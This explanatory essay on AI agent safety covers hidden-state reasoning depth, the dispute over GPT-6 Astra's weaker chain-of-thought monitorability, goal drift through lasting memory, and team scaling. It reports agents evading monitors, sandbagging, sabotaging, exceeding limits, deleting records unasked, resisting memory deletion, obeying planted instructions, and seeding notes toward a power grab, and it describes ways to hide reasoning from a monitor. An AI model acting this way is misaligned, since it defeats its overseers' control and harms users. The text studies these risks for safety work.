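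A scaffold could store hidden states instead of notes. A hidden state is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that one layer of the network passes to the next. If the model reads the previous day's numbers each day, works on them and stores new ones, then by Friday the store may hold the product of a chain of computation with no readable point since Monday. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no bound based on the model's size and the length of the text can cover such a memory. A bound based on the number of calls is possible, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues find this kind of memory somewhat less worrying than hidden states that replace every written token, because the cycle of storing and rereading is slower, but they still count it as a real loss.

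Copies can also lengthen the chain of unread computation. If each copy writes out its own reasoning but sends hidden states to the others, every hand-over adds at least one unread pass, and a relay of 1,000 hand-overs has an unread chain of about 60,000 layer-steps. If the copies also reason in hidden states, each adds all the computation it did before handing over. Copies of one model are well suited to communicating this way because they share the same weights, so one copy should be able to use another's hidden states without conversion.

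Depth measures only the length of a chain, so it is a poor guide to how much unread work happens in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that if models already reason in long unread chains, the measure does not change when they switch from text messages to hidden ones.

Codex's compacted history contains an encrypted item, which raises a different problem. If OpenAI can decrypt it into ordinary text, the encryption doesn't lengthen the unread chain of reasoning, but outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

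### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These questions became public on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that a block of layers runs several times over the same token, and its output goes straight back into the block without passing through text. Reusing the same weights saves money, and Kahn cites research in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

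The first reactions were severe. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. He told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators had to piece together what happened.

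OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the written reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argued that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. The model still writes tokens, and the loop adds hidden computation before each one, just as extra layers would. A model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer tokens, but Raschka noted that a larger model has the same effect.

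He is right about depth itself, since running 60 layers twice gives the same chain as running 120 layers once. But looping makes depth much easier to increase. A deeper ordinary model takes longer and costs more to train from the start, whereas a developer can increase the number of loops in a finished model. It isn't clear that using many loops is worthwhile. One small research model, trained with 32 loops on average, could make use of 64, but the largest looped model in the published literature uses only two.

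Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, but Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate that even a doubling equals years of growth under the standard design. Astra is still far from the chains of 600,000 layer-steps in the example above, and several of the critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

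Nobody knows how much unread reasoning an agent needs before it can do serious harm. Researchers who tested models without written reasoning estimated that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can manage tasks twice as long, though they have little confidence in the exact figure. An agent might not need to work out its whole plan silently. If it could work out silently that its monitor ignores one part of the record, such as comments in code, it could write the rest of its reasoning there.

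### Do the words mean what they seem to mean?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A monitor can often use reasoning that isn't fully faithful, as long as the text lets it tell whether the model did a particular thing, such as cheat on a test. Researchers call this property monitorability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a model learns to write by imitating people, which is a decent reason to expect it to use words in its chain of thought roughly as people do. Later training works partly against this, because rewarding a model for solving hard problems favours any text that helps it get the answer, including text that no person could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure has so far shaped the chain of thought less than the imitation of human writing has, but that this may change if developers scale such training up.

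Opaque serial depth cannot detect this kind of failure. Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as readable even if training has garbled them. They chose this rule so that a company can calculate the measure before it trains a model. A low depth therefore shows only that long reasoning has to pass through text, so somebody still has to test the text.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed such tests in 2025. In one kind, a monitor reads the chain of thought and has to tell whether the researchers changed something in the prompt. In another, it has to identify which steps led to a correct answer. In a third, it has to predict some property of the response.

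In 2025, other researchers tried to make models hide their reasoning. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they chose tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought and looked for prompts that would let it succeed without the monitor noticing. The models struggled to do this. The result is some of the best support for monitoring the chain of thought, but it applies only to tasks that need one.

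Guan and colleagues followed two OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found little loss of monitorability on average. But on science questions where the prompt gave away the answer, the chain of thought grew shorter during training and became less useful to a monitor. Training may teach a model to write less reasoning when it can manage with less.

Astra brought a larger change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller account, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a test of more than 13,000 tasks in which OpenAI instructed models to alter their reasoning.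 For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT‑5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT‑5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI considers a high score undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so unasked.

When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote far less. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

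OpenAI cautions that most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. The company found no sign of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from depth, because a model that can't encode its reasoning secretly still has to write down a long plan. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. If those monitors relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from Astra writing down less evidence of its misbehaviour.

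The same difficulty affects any measure that depends on what a model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised that part to stress that the measure counts only reasoning the model puts into words.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why monitorability fell, though Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with a deeper network being a significant cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Developers often train one model on another's output, and Sheffield and colleagues warn that even a shallow model might learn a skill for hidden writing this way that it could not have learned alone. They also advise caution about rewarding or penalising the chain of thought itself, since this can make it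 less informative.

Even honest, legible reasoning helps only if somebody acts on it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cyber tasks with a limited scope. According to Financial Express, Astra often acknowledged the limits when reasoning but went past them anyway, completing a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. Stating the limits more explicitly reduced this a good deal. A monitor with the power to halt the agent could have used what it wrote to stop it. But a large system can write millions of pages, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and people would have to rely on other AI models to read most of them, and those models make mistakes.

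### Could better scaffolds replace larger models?

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that, for a given level of overall AI ability, he expected the world to be safer if more of that ability came from building models into good agents with scaffolds and less from the size of the models themselves. His reasons were that a weaker model is less likely to pursue a hidden aim successfully, that people can check the steps an agent takes, and that developers have less to gain from rewarding final results however the model reaches them. He also worried that if developers neglected scaffolds until after powerful models arrived, ability could then jump suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

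The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also argued that a designer can give a language agent its goal in words, such as "win the race", and the agent can draw on their ordinary meaning. In an earlier experiment, researchers instead rewarded a program for hitting targets along a boat-race course, and it learned to circle and hit the same few targets rather than race. Supporters also point out that a scaffold can check every plan before acting on it. And if each call to the model starts fresh, a hidden aim has little chance to carry over from one call to the next.

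These ideas are older than language agents. Christiano had earlier described HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies. Each participant does only what a person can do in a limited time, but together they might answer very hard questions. Factored cognition is the related research programme of splitting hard problems into pieces small enough to solve and check with little context. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a similar picture for AI as a whole. He imagined many services that people combine as needed, each with a defined task and limited time and resources, in place of a single agent with open-ended aims.

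Today's scaffolds resemble these designs but aren't automatically as safe. Some problems may not divide into independent parts, and a checker who sees only one part can miss what the parts do together. The subagent that left eleven odd cases out of its report on 600 double charges made a small error of this kind. HCH also assumes that people understand the helpers' aims. A scaffold calls a trained model, and some developers now also use rewards for results to train that model to manage subagents. Christiano's argument is much weaker for models trained this way, because it relied on people being able to judge the steps.

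Critics of the scaffold route also worry about selection among scaffolds. Anyone who can program can change an open scaffold and share the new version, and others copy whatever seems to work. A scaffold that pursues profit aggressively, or produces flattering reports of its own success, may spread faster than a careful one, even if nobody intends that. The argument is speculative, but the *Darwin Gödel Machine* agent that got a perfect score by disabling its detector is a small example of the mechanism.

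Plain language can be ambiguous. In 2023 a user of AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, said that he had asked it to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes and that it then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. His request was clear about what to find but didn't specify what to do next. Models can also attach unexpected meanings to text. Researchers found strings of tokens that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. Later models don't share those particular faults, but nobody can assume that a model reads every phrase as a person would.

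The separate parts of a scaffold may also make it easier for an agent to modify itself. To change its own aims, a network would first have to understand billions of weights. In a scaffold, the goals may sit in a text file, the memory in a database and the safety check in a short program, and an agent with access could edit each of them. The same separation lets engineers lock those files and record every change, so the danger depends heavily on the permissions they give the agent. Christiano's trade would require similar care with stored notes that might shift an agent's aims, and with teams of agents that might follow safety rules less closely than one agent does.

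Larger models are not always harder to read, as measured by depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a bound of 5,728 for the smallest Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights, and only 4,096 for a model with 91 billion weights that uses just some of them for each token. But a larger model can usually do more within each pass. If a small model in a scaffold needs to write ten steps where a large one writes two, a monitor has more reasoning to check, and Christiano's preference seems reasonable when the two are equally able.

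Developers, however, improve models and scaffolds together rather than holding ability fixed, and they put their best model into the best scaffold they can build. Better models and better scaffolds both raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Writing out long reasoning is slow and expensive, so competition gives developers a reason to have models do some of their reasoning without writing it down.

Firm limits could keep some of the advantage. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to calculate the opaque serial depth of each planned system, including its memory and the messages between its agents, and to publish the result alongside direct tests of monitorability. A company could calculate this before it spends anything on training, while it can still choose a design that keeps the reasoning in text.

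## Can lasting memory change what a system aims at?

Plain-text notes keep an agent's work readable from one day to the next, but they also carry its conclusions forward. If the agent writes down on Tuesday which of the engineer's instructions it thinks matter most, it may pursue a slightly different goal on Wednesday, even though nobody has changed the model.

### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

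A model with weights θ draws its output y from a probability distribution P_θ(y | x, m), where x is the current request and m is the stored notes that the scaffold adds to the input. The weights stay the same between sessions, but each session turns mₜ into mₜ₊₁, which depends on the old notes and on whatever the agent wrote. The same request can therefore lead to different behaviour in a later session. Because the agent writes its own notes, it partly determines its own later inputs.

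Suppose the repair agent has created 40 fake customer records for a test and asks the engineer on Wednesday whether it may delete them. Two hours later she answers, "Of course, no need to ask about those." The agent writes, "Test records: no need to ask before deleting. Asking delayed the work by two hours." That note is accurate and harmless. On Thursday the agent shortens its notes file, which has grown too long, and the line becomes "Don't wait for permission to delete records." Two weeks later the shop asks the agent, which still has the same file, to tidy its refund database. The agent finds 900 entries that look like duplicates, some of which are real refunds, and deletes them all without asking.

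On Wednesday the agent put the engineer's approval ahead of speed, and two weeks later it did the opposite. This could be a change of aim, if an aim is whatever a system's choices reliably favour, or the agent may simply have lost the word "those". Putting Wednesday's conversation back into the input could show which. If the agent goes back to asking, it had a false belief about what the engineer wanted. If it takes in the conversation and still deletes records without asking, it makes more sense to speak of a changed aim. An outsider may also have written the line, in which case the agent is obeying planted text that it takes for the engineer's wishes. Experiments on drifting agents rarely separate these cases cleanly.

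### Learning from badly chosen tasks

Developers choose the tasks during training and can remove any that reward cheating, but customers choose them once the system is in use, and few of them think about what an agent might learn. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent judged by how many complaints it closes might similarly collect notes such as "Customers who get a second form to fill in rarely write back." The note is true and useful for closing complaints, but a few hundred like it would make the agent good at wearing customers down.

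The strength of this effect depends on the kind of memory. An agent with a notes file has to write the lesson down in words, where somebody can notice it. If the developer keeps training the weights during use, the score changes the network directly, and the lesson may never be written down.

### Reflection that persists

An agent could also change through its own thinking. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that a new belief can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same. A child who learns where meat comes from, for example, may become a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stored that conclusion, it would apply its old values to a larger group in every later session.

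Later sessions can also build on the stored conclusion, and the agent might gradually reduce a loose collection of values to one simpler, broader principle. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. His main example is a person who moves from common-sense morality to utilitarianism, which judges every act by its effect on total well-being. Utilitarianism can lead people to treat animals better, but a principle of reducing suffering, taken to an extreme, could recommend killing everyone who might suffer. Herd calls the process of values settling "value crystallization" and thinks it could help or harm alignment.

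*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) describes how an agent might come to question its goals. In the paper's example, an agent finishes sorting product reviews and asks what the sorting was for. The answer is to evaluate the product, so it asks what the evaluation was for, and the answer is that the user requested it. An agent that finds this habit useful might then ask why it follows the user's requests. Its training gives only a vague answer to that question, so it might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or that being harmless means forcing people to be safe.

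Herd adds that an agent with several open-ended goals has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking, since a later change of mind would put all of them at risk. Herd also reports, as an anecdote, a single test session in which Claude Opus 4.1 came up unprompted with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

One can object that asking how to reach a goal is different from asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers can train a model to stop at the user's request. A model with kind habits may also settle on kind goals. The answer depends on whether a model that habitually questions its subgoals also comes to question its top-level goal, and as of September 2025 Herd had found no experiment that tested this directly. The closest was a 2024 study in which Lucassen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4-generation models moved sensibly from a subgoal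 back to the goal it served.

### Spread through a shared store

If many copies of a model read and write the same store, a conclusion that one of them reaches can affect the rest. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that this would favour dangerous aims in particular. ("Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

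1. Developers will give models a memory that lasts across many tasks, because it makes them more useful.
2. Runs of the same model differ, and in some contexts a run will have a long-term aim that calls for influence over the future.
3. Such an aim gives the run a reason to make later runs share it, and the store provides the means. A run that only pursues today's test results has no comparable reason.
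4. Some later runs read what it wrote, take up the aim and write more of the same.
5. Over a long deployment, influence-seeking aims therefore become more common than they were at the start.
6. Many aims of this kind are dangerous.

Mallen gives the example of a model that, in certain contexts, dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory that people cannot read, so that later runs will care more about the issue. After enough rounds of this, the concern might be strong enough to motivate a covert attempt to take power over the company. Mallen grants that this motive may be justifiable.

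The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is a good one. A chain letter survives because it includes a request to copy it, even if hardly any readers do. Similarly, an aim that is very rare at first could come to dominate a store if it is the only one that promotes its own copying. Mallen worries less about bad habits spreading by accident, since a company would probably notice spoiled work and correct it, whereas a run that spreads an aim on purpose would try to avoid notice.

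The fourth step looks weakest to me only in the sense that nobody has put a number on it, so a small calculation helps.

Suppose each such note reaches 50 later runs before somebody deletes it. If one run in 100 adopts the aim and writes another note, each note leads to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 new ones, and the aim dies out. If one in 25 does so, each note leads to 2, and the number of new notes doubles every round. Adopting an aim takes much more than reading about it, and a model that treats notes as information rather than orders might stay well below the threshold of one in 50. The second step is also open to doubt, because it requires at least a few runs to have long-term aims already. Mallen calls the risk speculative and writes that there are no clear examples yet.

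### Measuring goal drift

The most careful experiments so far involve one long session rather than lasting memory. They are still relevant because, in both cases, earlier text affects the model's later choices.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions set a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one trading quarter. News stories and emails from stakeholders then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to switch. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

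drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if that is negative,

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, in the baseline (b) and in the test (e). An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

The experiment covered four models, with 20 random variations each. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every comparison. Part of the original drift may therefore come from how the agents interpreted their instructions, since a fund manager told to make profits could reasonably think that complaints about pollution deserve some weight.

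In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones.

To look for a cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in their record, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they do, a stored log of past actions could shift behaviour even if it contains no rule.

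Newer models do better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models with reasoning switched on resisted better, but in the hardest version, which included a long period pursuing another goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full. The other models mostly identified the right goal and bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which looks more like poor execution than a new aim.

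In another of their tests, an agent pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. When the models didn't switch, the old goal outlasted the instruction that had set it, which is close to what people fear from lasting memory. But the researchers could not tell whether the models overlooked the new instruction or disregarded it. The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, nearly all the models returned to that goal after taking over the record of an agent that had been drifting from it.

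Programming agents provide stronger evidence of a deliberate departure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and then 12 tasks in random order. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from friendly tips to warnings about legal trouble. They ran each experiment ten times.

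When told to favour speed, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. A second model that looked only for violations the agent had explicitly planned found the same rise, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But in some runs without the comments, the second model found no such planning, so those violations were probably mistakes.

Most of the drift went towards security and privacy, values that developers train into models. This suggests that the comments brought out an aim the agent already had, rather than giving it a new one, and that this aim then overrode the assigned rule. Many people would welcome an agent that refuses to write passwords into code, but a saboteur could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy in one case, when it stopped anonymising personal data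 after the comments stressed how useful the raw data was.

### Planted text and *Agents of Chaos*

An outsider can leave text for an agent to find, for example in the comments of a shared codebase. Lasting memory increases the risk because the agent may reread the text long after the outsider has gone. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) works through a hypothetical attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat services, memory files and scheduled tasks. Planted text could keep shaping behaviour if the system has no record of where each note came from and no way to clean its files. Scheduled tasks add to the risk because the agent can act on the text without anyone sending it a message.

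In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents with lasting memory, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts, chat channels and virtual machines. They kept a long-term memory file and daily logs, and could edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

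In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent called Ash to store in its memory a link to a set of rules that he could still edit, and he later added harmful instructions. Ash at first refused about half of them, but it eventually complied with all of them after he reworded them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent unauthorised emails. Ash was obeying planted text, and nothing in the case suggests that it valued those results for their own sake. Whether it complied depended on the wording of an instruction as well as on the act requested.

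Ash also shared the link with other agents when they asked about the rules, though neither the outsider nor the document had told it to. As in Mallen's scenario, harmful instructions passed from one agent towards others through stored text, but Ash had no apparent motive for sharing them.

In another case, Ash resisted deleting its memory, but not because it had a stable aim of self-preservation. A researcher whom Ash had named in public without their consent pressed it for bigger and bigger concessions. Ash removed names from its memory but refused to delete the whole file, replying that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". A few days later, an impostor posed as its owner in a new private channel, and Ash deleted all its memory and instruction files on request.

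Two agents came a little closer to forming a goal of their own when researchers told them to answer each other's messages. They exchanged messages for about an hour and, without being asked, began designing a protocol for coordinating agents before ending the exchange themselves. But the agents mostly waited for people to tell them what to do, even when told to act independently.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's channels. Their cases are good evidence that lasting memory can give an outsider lasting influence over an agent, but weak evidence that agents develop new aims by themselves.

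### Notes compared with updates to the weights

Developers could also let a system learn by changing its weights during use. This kind of memory differs from external memory in ways that matter for keeping an agent's aims from changing.

| | Readable notes | Updates to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How far can behaviour drift? | As far as text can push a fixed model | No fixed limit, as changes accumulate |
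| Can people inspect the change? | Yes, by reading the notes | Only indirectly, through tests and tools for studying the network |
| Can they undo it? | Yes, by deleting a line or restoring an old file | Yes, by restoring saved weights, but that discards everything learned since |

The limit on notes is looser than it sounds, because a model can play many roles if its input prompts it to. Still, removing the notes restores exactly the model that the developer tested. A memory made of internal numbers falls in between, because it is easy to delete but people can't read it. It also lengthens the chain of computation that no one reads.

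Deletion also has limits. It doesn't bring back the 900 refund entries or recall an email, and it may not even remove the information. Ash took the names out of its files and told the researcher that "the record is gone", then found that the current session still contained the whole conversation. Mallen also counts shared codebases and workplace chats as a kind of memory, and a lesson an agent has left there will survive the loss of its notes file.

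Reading a note does not always reveal its effect. A careful reader would worry about "Don't wait for permission to delete records", but might see no problem in a line about customers and second forms. A model could also hide a message in ordinary-looking text. Text files are far easier to copy than a model's weights, so a harmful set of notes could spread more easily than a harmful model.

### How memory can help

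Memory also helps overseers. A monitor that can read the agent's notes can trace the refund deletions back to Thursday's shortened line, rather than guess at the reason from the deletions alone. An honest agent can also give a better account of what it did if it has a good record of its earlier sessions.

Corrections last too. Once the engineer discovers the missing refunds, she can add "Ask before deleting any customer record", and every later session will start with that line. Retraining the model would take much longer and might change other things. Some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* came from too little memory. Ash caught the impostor in the first channel, where the chat account's fixed identity number exposed him, but the warning didn't carry over to the private channel. A note shared between the channels might have prevented the attack.

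Redwood Research suggests several defences that use the model's acceptable starting state to counter the spread of harmful aims. A fresh copy of the model can inspect the memory store for signs of trouble. Another copy, without access to the store, can monitor the main system's actions, though it may miss bad ones because it lacks context. Developers can also count how often agents refer to each note, keep several separate stores, or periodically delete the memory.

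Deleting everything would remove the engineer's correction along with the bad rule. It would be safer to keep such corrections in a separate file that the agent can read but can't change, and to let the rest of its notes expire.

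## What can many copies of a model do that one cannot?

Notes let one agent continue its work over several days, while running many copies lets a system get a great deal done in a single day. Training a model is expensive, but once it is trained, anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a thousand copies. People were arguing about what that many copies might achieve long before any model could repair a program.

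### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group, describes three forms of intellect far exceeding ours that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought each form could eventually lead to the others.

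Many copies of a model working together would be a collective. According to the reading-group summary, a single mind running 100 times as fast should do at least as well as a collective of 100 ordinary minds, because it doesn't have to split the task or send messages. A collective might still do better because its members can know different things and try different methods. But a fast mind could also try different methods in turn, and copies of one model are less diverse than most groups of people.

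*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists four ways in which software minds could cooperate better than people: copyability, perfect cooperation, improved communication and transfer of skills. Today's models can clearly be copied. A hospital that needs 1,000 more radiologists has to wait years for them, whereas a company whose model can read X-rays only needs more computers. Perfect cooperation is much less certain, since it depends partly on whether the copies share aims.

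One well-known argument about AI takeover relies on the number of AI systems, not on their being cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that systems with roughly human skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they were about as numerous as people and sought to disempower them. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast, describes a world with enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of such systems. The argument assumes that somebody could run that many and that the systems would try to disempower people, which their number cannot establish.

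### How many copies could a developer run?

A rough estimate needs only two quantities: N, the number of weights in the model, and D, the number of tokens in its training text. To produce one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every weight. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same amount of computing could generate

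6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could generate 45 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 3.2 billion in a year, so the same compute could run about 14,000 copies for a year. If training took 100 days, the chips used for it could run about 52,000 copies at once.

This estimate is too high in some respects. Agents read far more than they write, and reading also takes computing. Long inputs need extra operations that the 2N rule leaves out, and chips tend to work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. Other factors raise the estimate, since a large company has more chips than it used for one training run, and reinforcement learning can add a lot to the computing used for training. A copy-year also differs from a person-year, because a copy generates text much faster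 than anyone can type but may need thousands of tokens for something an expert sees at a glance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a much higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By the rule above, running one million copies for 100 days would take as much computing as training a model on about 290 trillion tokens, so he must be assuming far more computing than in the example, or slower copies. Running the eight billion copies in Karnofsky's scenario for a year would take about 560,000 times the training computation in the example. But a much smaller group could still matter, since 52,000 programmers would make up a very large software company.

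### Splitting the work and repeating it

Suppose the payment repair would take one agent 100 hours. It would spend 80 of them reading code, manuals and logs, which copies can share out, and 20 making fixes that it has to test one after another. With 100 copies, the reading takes 0.8 hours and the fixes still take 20, so the job is done in 20.8 hours, about 4.8 times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can be split among n copies, then

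speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 80 hours of a 100-hour job can be split among copies of a model, even a million copies cannot finish the job more than five times as fast as one copy, because the other 20 hours, spent on fixes, cannot be split.

Copies can also all attempt the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a task that a model completes 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in fourteen attempts is about 51%.

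| Copies | Speed-up if 80% of the work can be split | Chance of a success, independent attempts | Chance of a success, fully correlated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 19% | 5% |
| 14 | 3.9 | 51% | 5% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 99% | 5% |

Attempts are fully correlated if a model either always solves a given problem or never does. If such a model solves 5% of problems, a hundred copies of it solve the same 5%. Real models probably fall somewhere between this and full independence. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average. At least one of fourteen attempts succeeds 39% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above 50%.

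The 51% is also only the chance that at least one of the answers is correct. Somebody or something still has to recognise a correct one. That is easy when a program must pass a test, or when a burglar is trying keys and can see whether the door opens. There is no such test for fourteen explanations of why a bank failed, and a team that cannot tell them apart and picks one at random is back to a 5% chance of being right.

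Human groups may not scale well either. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed to have found that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. They did not settle whether this explained the decline. The cause matters for copies of a model, which could avoid some of the trouble scientists have keeping up with each other's work but would face the same hard problems.

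### Teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of agents that got no more computing. They tested 260 set-ups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. In some teams, the agents worked independently and their answers were joined together. In others, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, the agents debated among themselves, or both.

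| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team, relative change | Worst kind of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

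The finance questions divide naturally, because one agent can read a company's official filings while a second follows the news and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide naturally, because a single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. In the team, one agent handled the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Averaged over all the tasks and team types, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by −0.3%.

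Teams tended to help only where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, although their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

The researchers analyzed the tokens in each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. By this estimate, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. This does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. By the researchers' own measure of failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

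Larger teams also spend a greater share of their effort communicating. The number of turns rose roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team more than triples the number of turns. Extending the curve to ten agents gives about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent in its software-building tasks were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

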